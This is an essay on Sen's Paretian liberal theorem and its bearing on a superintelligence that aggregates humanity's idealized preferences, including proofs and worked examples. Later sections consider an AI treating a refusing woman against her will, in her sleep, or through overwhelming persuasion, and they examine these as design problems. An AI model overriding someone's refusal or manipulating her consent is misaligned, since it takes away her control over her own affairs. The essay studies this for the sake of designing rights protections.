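# Sen's Paretian liberal theorem and an AI that aggregates idealized preferences

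## Aggregated idealized preferences and protected personal choices

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one ranking or decision. In 1970 Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, proved that two modest demands on such a procedure, respect for unanimous preferences and a little room for private choice, can conflict. Most of the literature on his result concerns human societies, but the result also bears on some proposals for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. Under these proposals, the AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and anyone uneasy about that may ask for a guaranteed area of life in which she can refuse. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), one of the works that bring Sen's theorem to AI, applies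 it to models trained on human feedback.

### The vocabulary of social choice

A social state is a complete description of how things are for everyone, including their private affairs. Suppose a society has two members, Ana and Ben, and the only thing left to settle is whether each of them has pink or white walls at home. There are then four social states. "Ana's walls are pink" is not one of them, because it leaves the color of Ben's walls open. People rank whole states, so Ben's ranking can reflect a view about Ana's walls as well as his own.

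A profile is a list that gives every person's ranking of the social states. Here is one possible profile for Ana and Ben.

| Rank | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Ana pink, Ben white | both white |
| Second | both pink | Ana pink, Ben white |
| Third | both white | Ana white, Ben pink |
| Worst | Ana white, Ben pink | both pink |

Ana wants her own house to be pink and would mildly prefer Ben's to be white. Ben would like both houses to be white, but he cares more about his own.

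An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns a social ranking or a choice. It covers a range of possible profiles, not just the one people actually have. Majority voting on each pair of states is an aggregation rule. So is "copy Ana's ranking, whatever Ben thinks", since the definition does not require a rule to be fair or sensible. The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the collective preference may lack properties that the individual preferences had.

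The weak Pareto principle requires an aggregation rule to rank x above y for society whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes it as respect for unanimous individual preferences. Ana and Ben both rank "Ana pink, Ben white" above "both pink", so a rule that satisfies the principle must do the same. The principle is weak in that it does not apply if even one person is indifferent between the two options. It is hard to object to, at least at first sight, because a society that violated it would be overriding all its members.

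A person is decisive over a pair of states if the social ranking of that pair always follows hers, whichever state she prefers and whatever anyone else prefers. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) uses the example of wall colour to illustrate the familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white, other things being given, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly. In the example, Ana could be decisive between "Ana pink, Ben white" and "both white", two states that differ only in the colour of her walls. She prefers the first, so society would rank it higher even though Ben prefers the second. If she came to prefer white, society would rank "both white" higher.

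The definition of decisiveness doesn't mention privacy, so any restriction to private matters has to come from the choice of pairs. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper in economic theory, describes Sen's protected pairs as states that differ only in respects relevant to one individual, such as the colour of her wallpaper. Decisiveness over a public matter would let one person dictate the outcome for everyone. The same paper points out that in its example about state surveillance, Sen's condition would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspects of the surveillance. A person's personal sphere is the set of matters she is entitled to settle for herself, and decisiveness is a plausible rendering of liberty only within that sphere.

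With the profile in the table, a rule can rank "Ana pink, Ben white" first, which respects every unanimous preference and gives both of them the walls they want.

### Idealized preferences

Ana and Ben's rankings might be their actual preferences, the ones they hold today. Actual preferences often rest on mistakes, so a helper who followed them literally would not be much help. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, illustrates this with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring her that, because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the refrigerator. In another version, there is orange juice but it is poisonous, which she does not know, so giving it to her would defeat the purpose of her request.

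An idealized preference is what a person would want with fuller knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls working it out "extrapolation", and his version has three core directions. The first is more knowledge, as in the juice example. The second is considering more arguments. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. The third is self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Someone may believe that he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart, then drop the plan when he sees how much of it comes from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

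These steps take the AI away from anything the person has said or done. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things that an AI might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. Preferences of the last kind correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them, so someone has to choose how to derive them from the observed ones. Gabriel also cites Hume's view that full information and skill in choosing means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. If Hume is right, this kind of idealization may not make people kinder. Yudkowsky's version goes further by including people's wish to be better than they are, which he hopes will help make the idealized preferences more moral.

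### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extending this idealization from one person to all of humanity and having a superintelligence act on the result. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what people would want the AI to do if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

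On Arbital's account of aggregation, extrapolation might show that people coherently want not to be killed by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If extrapolated people disagreed about everything, we should conclude that the programmers had chosen a poor definition of extrapolation.

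Agreement here does not mean a head count. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to reflect the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so that a firm preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example is cheesecake. Suppose that our very distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that we cannot follow. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the same paper he took these rules out of the core of the proposal, and treated them as features that a good outcome might have.)

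CEV therefore requires less than unanimity, and unanimity is its easiest case. If every extrapolated person firmly preferred x to y, it is hard to see what could justify such an AI in choosing y when x was available. Satisfying the weak Pareto principle over idealized preferences is close to the minimum one would expect of it. The idea behind CEV is not unusual in the field. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), dominant practice assumes that an AI serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. The paper rejects that assumption, partly because it fits poorly with the variety of people's interests and uses for AI.

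### Why anyone would want an opt-out

CEV may still need special protection for individuals. In the pizza example, the AI stays out because people disagree, and that protection lasts only as long as the disagreement. If extrapolated humanity converged on a view about what one particular woman should eat, or how she should worship, the AI would have a case for acting, and her dissent would be one voice among billions. Gabriel mentions the beliefs people already hold about others' sexuality and private behaviour, and warns that an AI that counted these beliefs automatically could restrict those others' freedom. He describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation.

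Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He called this "a real possibility". One of his correspondents, Christian Rovner, objected that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked him whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves," which amounts to a demand for a personal sphere.

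Yudkowsky still declined to write a bill of rights into the starting design. He argued that an AI can learn what people regard as inalienable only from people, so programmers who fixed the list in advance would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a collective procedure can decide to give individuals full control over their own affairs, whereas a system of purely individual control could never vote itself back into a collective one. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt a bill of rights by itself.

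This is a serious argument against a hasty list of rights, but Rovner asked for a guarantee, and a prediction that the majority will grant people their spheres is not one. Yudkowsky also conceded that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct. The argument from reversibility can also count against relying on the majority, because a majority that used its first vote to disenfranchise a fifth of humanity would have taken a step that the excluded fifth could not undo.

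A person might want protection from her own extrapolated self too. Yudkowsky thought that, between human beings, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He did not apply this rule to superintelligence, and thought that a genie which carried out a fatal wish after an ignored warning would be little better than a murder weapon. Someone could agree with him about fatal wishes and still want the final say over the color of her walls, her diet or her religion. She might also want protection because a flawed extrapolation could attribute to her a wish that no version of her would have.

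### What opting out could mean

An opt-out right guarantees a person the power to keep the AI's aggregate judgement from applying within their personal sphere. The term covers at least three different powers.

Ana might have the power to decide a private matter, such as the colour of her walls. Whether she says pink or white, the AI treats her answer as final. This power is decisiveness restricted to pairs of states that differ only in her own affairs.

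Ana might have only a veto over particular acts. If the AI proposes to paint her pink walls white, she can refuse and they stay pink. But if her walls were already white and she wanted them pink, a veto wouldn't help, so how useful it is depends on how things stand when the AI makes its proposal. Proposals for CEV already include vetoes, but other people hold them and they cover far more. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one tolerant person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return a single yes or no. Arbital's later account describes a procedure in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors gets an up-or-down vote on the plan drawn from everyone's extrapolated volition. Either check could stop the whole project, but neither would let Ana keep her walls pink while the rest of it went ahead.

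Or she might be able to leave the AI's reach altogether, so that none of its acts affected her, even in ways she would never have thought to list. Yudkowsky discussed people whose philosophy would give every individual a private universe, and he worried about infants. An infant's own volition, read literally, might not include growing into an adult human, and a strict right of exit would let the infant act on that volition. Somebody would have to decide who is competent to leave. Exit could also be dangerous, because the AI presumably could not rescue a person it cannot affect.

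Ana could have any one of these powers without the others. She could choose the color of her walls but live under the AI's rules in everything else, or stop a medical treatment without being able to pick a different one. Sen's framework fits the power to decide most directly. A veto is roughly half of decisiveness because it works in only one direction, and exit changes which social states are possible.

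Ana and Ben's walls caused no trouble, but theirs was one convenient profile among many. An AI acting for all of humanity would have to handle any profile the extrapolation produced, including those in which people care a great deal about how others live. Could a single AI always both follow the unanimous idealized preferences of the people it serves and guarantee each of them a protected sphere of personal choice?

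## Sen's theorem and its proof

The answer is no, if "always" covers every combination of preferences that people could have. Sen proved this in a six-page paper in 1970. His theorem applies to every kind of aggregation rule, so the proof holds whether a parliament or a superintelligence uses the rule.

### Three conditions and a ranking without cycles

Sen imposes three conditions on an aggregation rule.

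Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every logically possible profile. Each person's ranking must be consistent, so someone who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Beyond that, people may rank the social states in any order, ties included. A designer can't exclude a profile because it is unlikely or because its preferences are spiteful.

The weak Pareto principle, as before, makes society rank x above y whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y.

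Minimal liberalism requires at least two people to be decisive, each over at least one pair of states. Sen also stated a stronger condition that gives every person such a pair, but the theorem needs only the weaker one. Requiring just one decisive person would be too weak, because a dictatorship would meet that requirement.

The social ranking that the rule produces must also compare every pair of states, though ties are allowed, and it must not contain a cycle. Sen calls a rule that meets this requirement a social decision function. Cycles are excluded so that society can always choose a best option from any finite set. If you start with any option in the set and keep moving to one that beats it, then without cycles you can never return to an option you have left, so you must eventually stop at one that nothing else in the set beats. If there is a cycle, the options in it form a set with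 no best member, because each is beaten by another.

This is less than full consistency, since a social ranking could put x above y and y above z but declare x and z tied. We would probably call that muddled in an individual, but it doesn't prevent a choice, because x is still a best option.

### The proof

Suppose some rule met all these requirements. Let person 1 be decisive over the pair x and y, and person 2 over the pair z and w. The two pairs may be identical, share one state or have no state in common. Unrestricted domain lets us choose any profile, so in each case we can rule out the rule by finding one profile on which the requirements conflict.

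If the pairs are identical, let person 1 prefer x to y and person 2 prefer y to x. Society must then rank x above y and also y above x, which no ranking can do. The Pareto principle plays no part here. The rule has simply handed one matter to two people, and a careful designer would avoid that. (The philosopher Allan Gibbard later found a less obvious clash between two people's spheres that doesn't need the Pareto principle either.)

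Now suppose the pairs share one state. Let w be the same state as x, so that person 2 is decisive over z and x. Person 1 ranks x first, then y, then z. Person 2 ranks y first, then z, then x. Since person 1 prefers x to y, society ranks x above y. Both prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. Since person 2 prefers z to x, society ranks z above x, which completes a cycle.

This case can arise with Ana and Ben's walls. Suppose each now wants pink walls at home but cares more that the neighbor's walls are white. Ana is decisive between "Ana pink, Ben white" and "both white", and she prefers the first. Ben is decisive between "both pink" and "Ana pink, Ben white", and he prefers the first. Society therefore ranks "both pink" above "Ana pink, Ben white", and ranks that above "both white". But Ana and Ben both prefer "both white" to "both pink", because each would give up pink walls at home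 to have the neighbor's walls white.

In the remaining case, the two pairs have no state in common. This can't happen if only the two houses vary, because any pair of states that differ only in Ana's walls shares a state with any pair that differ only in Ben's. It can happen if something else also varies, such as whether the town builds a road. The profile that produces the contradiction involves four states.

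| Rank | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | w | y |
| Second | x | z |
| Third | y | w |
| Worst | z | x |

Person 1 is decisive over x and y and prefers x, so society ranks x above y. Both people prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. Person 2 is decisive over z and w and prefers z, so society ranks z above w. Both people prefer w to x, so society ranks w above x. Each of the four states is therefore ranked below another.

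Adding people or states would not give society a best state. If the added people all have the same ranking as person 2, the unanimous preferences stay unanimous and the two decisive people keep their powers. If everyone ranks the added states below those in the cycle, the Pareto principle requires society to do the same, so none of the added states can be best.

The argument is short enough to check by hand, and a computer has also checked it. *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory* (Gammie 2008) formalizes the proofs of Sen's theorem and Arrow's, following a book that Sen also published in 1970. The file on Sen's theorem, *Theory Sen*, splits the three cases into seven, because the shared state can be either member of either pair and two identical pairs can list their members in either order.

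Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, arrive at the same four-state profile and cycle from a more general question. They suppose that, for certain pairs, society may rank y above x only if every individual consents, and they ask which collections of such pairs allow an acceptable aggregation rule. No acceptable rule exists if the collection contains what they call a crown. In the smallest crown, x and z are each protected in this way against both y and w, but x and z are not protected against each other, nor are y and w. They describe their conclusion as negative and akin to Sen's, although they also find some natural constraints under which aggregation is possible.

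### Lady Chatterley's Lover

Sen illustrated the theorem with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel, then notorious for its sexual content. Commentators usually call his two characters Prude and Lewd. There are three social states: in a, Prude reads the book; in b, Lewd reads it; and in c, nobody does.

Prude ranks the states c, a, b. He would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c. He would like to read the book, but he would like even more to see Prude read it, and he thinks leaving it unread would be a waste.

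It seems reasonable to let each man decide whether he himself reads a book when the alternative is that nobody reads it. Prude is then decisive over a and c, and Lewd over b and c. The social ranking follows in three steps:

1. Prude prefers c to a, so society ranks c above a.
2. Lewd prefers b to c, so society ranks b above c.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so society ranks a above b.

So society ranks a above b, b above c and c above a. This is the case in which the two protected pairs share a state, here c. Giving the book to Prude overrides his right not to read it, and locking it away overrides Lewd's right to read it. If each man acts as he likes within his own sphere, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. The result is b, though both men prefer a.

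The example depends on meddling preferences, which are preferences about what happens inside another person's sphere. They are strong enough that Prude would read a book he detests to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd would give up a book he would enjoy to have Prude read it.

### What the theorem does not assume

The proof works for any two protected pairs that belong to different people, whether the pairs concern public or private matters. A designer therefore does not avoid the theorem by choosing more private pairs.

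Sen's result also doesn't seem to depend much on which account of freedom is used to justify the two powers. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds the republican view that freedom means nobody has arbitrary power over you, has suggested parallels between his account and Sen's. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, Christian List sketched a formal version of republican freedom and argued that it is so similar to minimal liberalism that a version of Sen's result applies to it.

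Even decisiveness is more than the proof needs. In the four-state profile, person 1 used the power to put x above y but not y above x, and person 2 used only the power to put z above w. Sen therefore proved a stronger version of the theorem, in which each person's power works in only one direction. This version requires x to differ from z and y to differ from w.

A veto is a one-way power of this kind, so the stronger version is relevant to people who want only to refuse. Suppose that both houses are pink and an AI is considering changes. Ana might have only the right to insist on the present state, as a whole, over one that differs from it only in her walls, and Ben might have the same right concerning his. Both are then defending the same state, so x and z are identical and the theorem does not apply. One rule respects both vetoes and every unanimous preference, and declares all other pairs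 tied. Any cycle under this rule would have to include one person's veto, which ranks the present state above a rejected one, followed by unanimous preferences that lead from the rejected state back to the present one. That person would then have to prefer the rejected state to the present one, which contradicts the veto.

But a veto like this lapses as soon as the AI changes anything else. A veto worth having would let Ana keep her pink walls whatever happened to Ben's, and let Ben keep his whatever happened to Ana's. Ana could then put "Ana pink, Ben white" above "both white", and Ben could put "both pink" above "Ana pink, Ben white". If each cares more about the neighbor's walls than about their own, the earlier cycle returns.

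### Arrow's theorem and the demand for a ranking

Sen built on a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In 1951 Arrow proved that, with three or more options, four conditions can't all hold if the social ranking must be fully consistent, or transitive. The first two are unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle. The third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The fourth, non-dictatorship, requires that nobody be decisive over every pair.

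An obvious reply to Arrow is that society needs only a best option, not a transitive ranking, and that avoiding cycles is enough to guarantee one. Gammie proves that this reply works by using a rule that ranks x above y if everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone finds it strictly better, and ties them if neither ranks above the other. With Prude and Lewd, this rule ranks a above b, as both of them do, and ties c with each of the others. The ranking is not transitive, since b ties with c and c ties with a, yet a is above b. But no option ranks above a or c, so both are best options, and the rule satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions.

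The rule doesn't give anyone a protected choice. Lewd prefers reading the book himself to leaving it unread, but society ranks the two options as tied because Prude objects. By Sen's theorem, any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and avoids cycles at every profile must violate minimal liberalism. Relaxing transitivity while still ruling out cycles therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility but not Sen's. However, Sen's minimal liberalism is a stronger condition than Arrow's requirement that there be no dictator.

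Independence is not among Sen's conditions, and Gammie's formal proof does not use it. But decisiveness implies part of it. If Ana is decisive over x and y and strictly prefers one to the other, society must rank the pair as she does, however anyone ranks the other states. The Pareto principle works pair by pair in the same way. For pairs that neither condition settles, a rule may use other information in the profile, such as how high each person places a state in her whole list. So someone who rejects Arrow's argument by rejecting independence must still answer Sen's.

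An AI that chooses without ranking the states avoids Sen's contradiction only if his conditions are limited to pairs. Christian Geist considered this kind of choice in a 2009 lecture on Sen's paper, using the same three states. The AI could choose a from a and b, b from b and c, and c from a and c, and each choice would respect the conditions. With all three states available, it could choose a, for example, without contradicting itself, because Sen states the conditions only for pairs. Geist calls this "cheating", and it is hard to disagree. If Prude has a right not to read the book, the AI should not make him read it merely because a third option is available. The conditions can be extended to larger sets by forbidding the AI to choose a state when another is available that everyone prefers, or that the person decisive over the two prefers. Prude's right then excludes a, the Pareto principle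 excludes b and Lewd's right excludes c, so the AI may not choose any of the three.

### What "impossible" means

The theorem guarantees only that every rule breaks one of the conditions at some profile. A rule may still satisfy all of them at many other profiles. Ana and Ben's original preferences, for instance, created no conflict between the conditions.

If we leave ties aside, Prude and Lewd can each rank the three states in six ways, which gives 36 possible profiles. Only two produce a cycle: the profile above and its mirror image, in which the two men have swapped attitudes. At each of the other 34, a ranking without cycles can respect both men's rights and every preference they share. People don't pick their preferences at random, so these counts don't imply a one-in-eighteen chance of conflict. A cycle might last for years between neighbors who can't stand each other's habits and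 never arise between neighbors who mind their own business.

A guarantee must also cover the preference profiles in which respecting unanimity conflicts with protecting individual choices. Anyone who promises both must either have grounds for thinking that such profiles won't arise or decide in advance which promise to limit when they do. The main ways to avoid the conflict are to exclude profiles with certain meddling preferences, limit the Pareto principle, let people waive their rights, or define rights as permitted actions instead of powers over the social ranking.

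### The first exchanges

The journal that had published the theorem printed two critical papers and a reply by Sen in its last issue of 1971. In one of the papers, Hillinger and Lapham accepted the proof but denied that Sen's condition captured liberalism. They argued that when a person's choice affects the welfare of others, there is no general presumption that she should be free to make it.

Sen replied that liberalism in this sense protects a person's choice only as long as nobody objects to it. It therefore requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle and does nothing for minority rights or privacy. He called it an "empty box". An opt-out right built on it would be useless to Ana, who needs the right when others want to overrule her. Sen also denied implying that forcing someone to read a book is worse than preventing someone else from reading it. The theorem needs no such comparison,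 since it gives each man the same kind of power over his own reading.

Sen's reply seems right as far as it goes, but the flaws in a rival definition don't show that his own is good. He admitted that the theorem's practical importance depends on how one interprets liberalism, and that his critics were entitled to question his interpretation. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review, compares the 1971 exchange with another in 1996, in which Buchanan and Mueller took up the criticism. It concludes that the different perspectives in these exchanges all led to the view that Sen's liberalism is rather "illiberal".

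A profile records the order of people's preferences but not their strength. In the other 1971 paper, *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Ng argued that the paradox of social choice could be solved if society knew how strong people's preferences were and could compare them across individuals. He accepted that this is difficult, and so regarded liberalism as a partial solution. Presumably the idea is that how you sleep matters far more to you than to anyone else, so letting you decide is a fair substitute for measuring how strongly everyone feels about it.

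Comparing the strength of people's preferences would not make Sen's conditions compatible. Lewd is decisive over b and c however strongly Prude feels, and a unanimous preference counts under the Pareto principle however weak it is. Such comparisons could still help society decide whose wishes should prevail. If Prude's horror at the book were mild and Lewd's longing for it intense, that would be a reason to let Lewd have it. But a rule that settled the case by strength of feeling would still break one of the conditions, even if it had a good reason to, and so would a version of CEV that weighs wishes by their strength.

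## The theorem when preferences are idealized

Idealization can be treated as a function that takes the actual profile of preferences and returns an idealized one. An AI built on CEV would apply this function first and then aggregate the result. The function can't idealize each person's preferences separately, because Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the ways people would influence each other. Ana's idealized ranking may therefore depend on what Ben is like.

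Gabriel lists two difficulties with aligning AI by the methods of social choice, and idealization helps with only one of them. One is that individual preferences are often inconsistent, which more reflection might fix. The other is the impossibility theorems, which assume that each person's ranking is already consistent, as Prude's and Lewd's are in Sen's example.

A designer must also decide whether actual or idealized preferences govern the personal spheres. In a fully idealized design, both the Pareto principle and the spheres follow idealized preferences. In a mixed design, the Pareto principle follows idealized preferences, but each person gets what she actually chooses within her own sphere.

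### Spheres that follow idealized preferences

Sen's theorem applies to the fully idealized design if we replace unrestricted domain with a weaker condition, that the AI's rule must cover every profile the map can produce. The AI can keep all its promises if the map never produces a profile that creates a cycle. If the map can produce even one such profile, the contradiction follows as before, because the proof doesn't depend on where the rankings came from.

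The cycle in the proof requires only that person 1 prefers x to y within her sphere, person 2 prefers z to w within his, and everyone prefers y to z and w to x. The rest of the profile can be anything. To rule out the cycle, the designer needs a reason to believe that idealized people will never have these four preferences together, and knowledge and consistency don't provide one. Whether reflection would make people stop wanting to run each other's lives is a separate question.

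Idealization might have to change people's preferences a good deal to prevent cycles. According to *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, cycles can't occur, with or without the Pareto principle, if each person's preferences about her own private attributes are independent of all other attributes. Independence here has to mean more than wanting the same thing at home whatever the neighbors do, because Ana and Ben each wanted pink walls whatever color the other had, and their preferences still produced a cycle.

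A designer could instead build the map to delete meddling preferences, which are wishes about other people's private lives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that correcting preferences always brings in norms from outside them. For example, somebody has to decide what counts as "full information", because the preferences themselves don't settle it. A map that deleted all meddling preferences might be a good one. But its designer would have resolved the conflict between unanimity and liberty before aggregation began, and could no longer claim that the AI merely does what people would want.

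The fully idealized design has another drawback, unrelated to cycles. The AI could paint Ana's pink walls white while she protested and still respect her right as the design defines it, because idealized Ana prefers white. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's actual decision and her extrapolated wish "distance". The distance is short if she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, medium if she would need extended education and argument, and long if her present self would find it incomprehensible. An explanation would soon end Ana's protest if the distance were short, but if it were long, someone else would be exercising her right for reasons she could never follow. If she wanted an opt-out because she distrusts extrapolation, this one would be useless to her, because extrapolation decides when she opts out.

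### Spheres that follow actual choices

The mixed design gives Ana what she presumably intended. It also creates a sharper conflict than Sen's, since it needs only one right-holder and two states. Published applications of Sen's theorem to AI don't seem to discuss this conflict, but it follows from the definitions in two steps.

Mira is seventy and her memory is getting worse. The AI offers her a safe treatment that would make her memory better than it has ever been, and she refuses. Let x be the state in which she stays as she is, and y the state in which she has the treatment and nothing else changes. Idealized Mira, who knows what the treatment is like and has thought about it for a very long time, prefers y. Everyone else also prefers y on reflection, if only because they wish her well.

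1. Everyone's idealized ranking puts y above x, so by the Pareto principle society ranks y above x.
2. The treatment falls within Mira's sphere and she actually chooses x, so society ranks x above y.

No ranking can satisfy both conditions. In Sen's framework, this conflict can't arise with only one decisive person, because if everyone prefers y to x, so does she, and the two conditions agree. A contradiction requires a second person with her own sphere. The mixed design, however, uses two rankings for Mira, and these can disagree even if no one else is involved. If she were the only person, the Pareto principle would reduce to following her idealized preference, leaving the old conflict between doing someone good and respecting her decision.

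Nobody in this story needs to be a meddler like Prude. Other people's idealized selves may be kind, and if idealization makes people kinder, as Yudkowsky hopes, unanimity about Mira's memory becomes more likely. If they were indifferent instead, the weak Pareto principle would not apply, but a common stronger version would rank y above x on idealized Mira's preference alone, since it requires only that someone prefers y and nobody prefers x.

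Giving Mira only a veto doesn't help either. Vetoes that all defend the present state were compatible with unanimity as long as the vetoes and unanimity were based on the same rankings. In the mixed design they are based on different rankings, so Mira can veto a treatment that she prefers on reflection.

The conflict arises only in some combinations of actual and idealized preferences.

| Mira's actual choice | Idealized Mira | Everyone else, idealized | Fully idealized design | Mixed design |
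|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | prefers no treatment | prefer treatment | no treatment | no treatment |
| refuses | prefers treatment | divided | treatment | no treatment |
| refuses | prefers treatment | prefer treatment | treatment | conflict |
| accepts | prefers no treatment | prefer no treatment | no treatment | conflict |

The mixed design protects Mira's refusal without contradiction whenever at least one person, on reflection, would side with it. Among eight billion people, someone probably would, so strict unanimity may be rare. But CEV requires less than unanimity. If the AI acts on overwhelming agreement, one dissenter isn't enough to protect Mira's refusal, and the AI needs some other instruction about whether to treat her.

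### Treatment against her refusal

The best reply is that the story describes its two states in too little detail. A complete description can include how an outcome came about. *Single-crossing dominance* accepts Sen's version of liberalism only where the states do specify personal matters, and whether Mira agreed to an operation on her own brain is surely a personal matter. "Mira has the treatment" then covers two states, one in which she consents and one in which the AI treats her against her refusal. Idealized people might all rank treatment with consent first, no treatment second, and treatment against her refusal last. Once she has refused, treatment with consent is no longer available. Everyone would then prefer no treatment to treatment against her refusal, so the Pareto principle would support her sphere.

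There is a lot to be said for this. People often care how a benefit reaches them, and wanting to be asked doesn't look like a mistake that more knowledge would correct. The reply also gives the AI something useful to do, which is to try to make the best state available again. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A friend could advise him to take B, or open both boxes and let him look. She could also hand him B regardless, or quietly move the diamond into A. Advice and a look inside leave the decision with Fred. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, has similar hopes for what he calls Choice Engines, AI tools that could help people overcome missing information and behavioral biases while preserving their autonomy. If Mira's idealized preference lies at a short distance, an explanation will bring her round and nothing is left to fight about.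 (Moving the diamond has no counterpart in her case. The treatment that she refuses is the very thing that idealized Mira wants.)

At longer distances explanation may not work, and the result then depends on what idealized people think of her refusal. Suppose that without the treatment she will soon be unable to recognize her children, and that she refuses because she wrongly believes the AI would copy her memories and sell them. Idealized Mira might well prefer being treated against her will to no longer recognizing her children, and others might agree. If so, let y be "treated against her refusal", and the same two steps lead to a conflict. The fuller description changes which cases produce a conflict but doesn't prevent conflicts altogether.

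The reply can also fail because of what the AI does beforehand. The AI might treat Mira in her sleep without asking. That state involves neither consent nor refusal, and idealized people might not object to it very much. Or the AI might be so persuasive that it could get anyone to consent to anything. Then the top-ranked state would always be available but would mean very little. So a right to refuse also needs some safeguards on whether and how the AI asks.

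Even where the reply succeeds, Mira's safety depends on how idealized people feel about force. She would be relying on a prediction about extrapolated humanity, much like Yudkowsky's guess that it would adopt a bill of rights. The prediction may be right, but a designer who has promised her an opt-out must still decide what the AI does if the prediction is wrong.

### CEV's rule and the book

Prude reads the book in state a, Lewd reads it in b, and nobody reads it in c. If idealization leaves the two men's rankings unchanged, Prude ranks the states c, a, b from best to worst, and Lewd ranks them a, b, c. On Arbital's account of CEV, the AI should act where extrapolated people agree and stay out where they don't. Both men prefer a to b, but they disagree about how each of these compares with c. So the AI acts on their shared preference for a over b and otherwise leaves them alone.

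If the AI leaves them alone, they end up at b again. That is the only state that both of them rank below another, and the AI's only instruction was to rank b lower in that comparison.

The AI could try to act on the agreement by keeping the book from Lewd. But Prude still won't read it, so the result is c, which Lewd likes least. The men agreed that b is worse than a, but not that it is worse than c, so the AI has taken Prude's side in a dispute it was supposed to stay out of. Yudkowsky's early suggestion that preventing things should need less agreement than bringing them about makes this mistake easy to make. The AI could instead bring about a, which *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) describes as the state in which Prude is forced to read the book. Both men prefer this to b, but it ends Prude's right to leave a book unread.

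Much depends on the starting point. If the men would end up at b when left to themselves, a is an improvement they both accept, and CEV's rule seems to favor it. But if someone locked the book in a cupboard before the AI arrived, the starting point is c. Every change from c makes Prude unhappy, so the two men would not agree to open the cupboard. Prude would then get his favorite outcome because someone had locked the book away.

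*A Model for the Capability Approach* also notes that Sen's example doesn't give the two men independent domains, because at most one of them can read the book. A superintelligence could print a second copy, but that wouldn't solve the general problem, since a cycle arose in Ana and Ben's case even though each had their own walls.

When two people want different juices and you can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests looking for a juice that one likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and perhaps flipping a coin to decide who wins. A coin toss between a and c would avoid b, but either result would override one man's choice about his own reading. Arbital also considers a single person with circular tastes, who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could give her whatever she would pick from all three at once, find out which she would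 enjoy most, or let her choose her own toppings. These remedies are hard to transfer to Prude and Lewd. Any rule for picking from all three states on behalf of both men breaks one of Sen's conditions, including a rule that compares their enjoyment, and letting them choose for themselves leads back to b.

Perhaps the AI should accept b. Yudkowsky thought CEV would create a reasonable place to live if it chose a small set of background rules and did not optimize every detail of individual lives. "Everyone chooses her own reading" is an attractive background rule. But he called such features guesses and kept them out of the starting design. An AI that adopted the rule would sometimes leave people with a state they all, on reflection, rank below another available one.

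### Following only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit (2022) reach a similar idea by a different route in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on AI governance. They distinguish an AI's alignment with its operator from social alignment, which is its alignment with everyone it affects. They accept Arrow's conclusion that there is in general no satisfactory way to build a complete social ranking. They propose that the AI instead follow a partial ordering, which includes only the comparisons on which society generally agrees, such as that saving lives is desirable. The AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts this ordering. Where people disagree, the ordering does not rank the options, and governance has to resolve the conflict or leave people free to choose.

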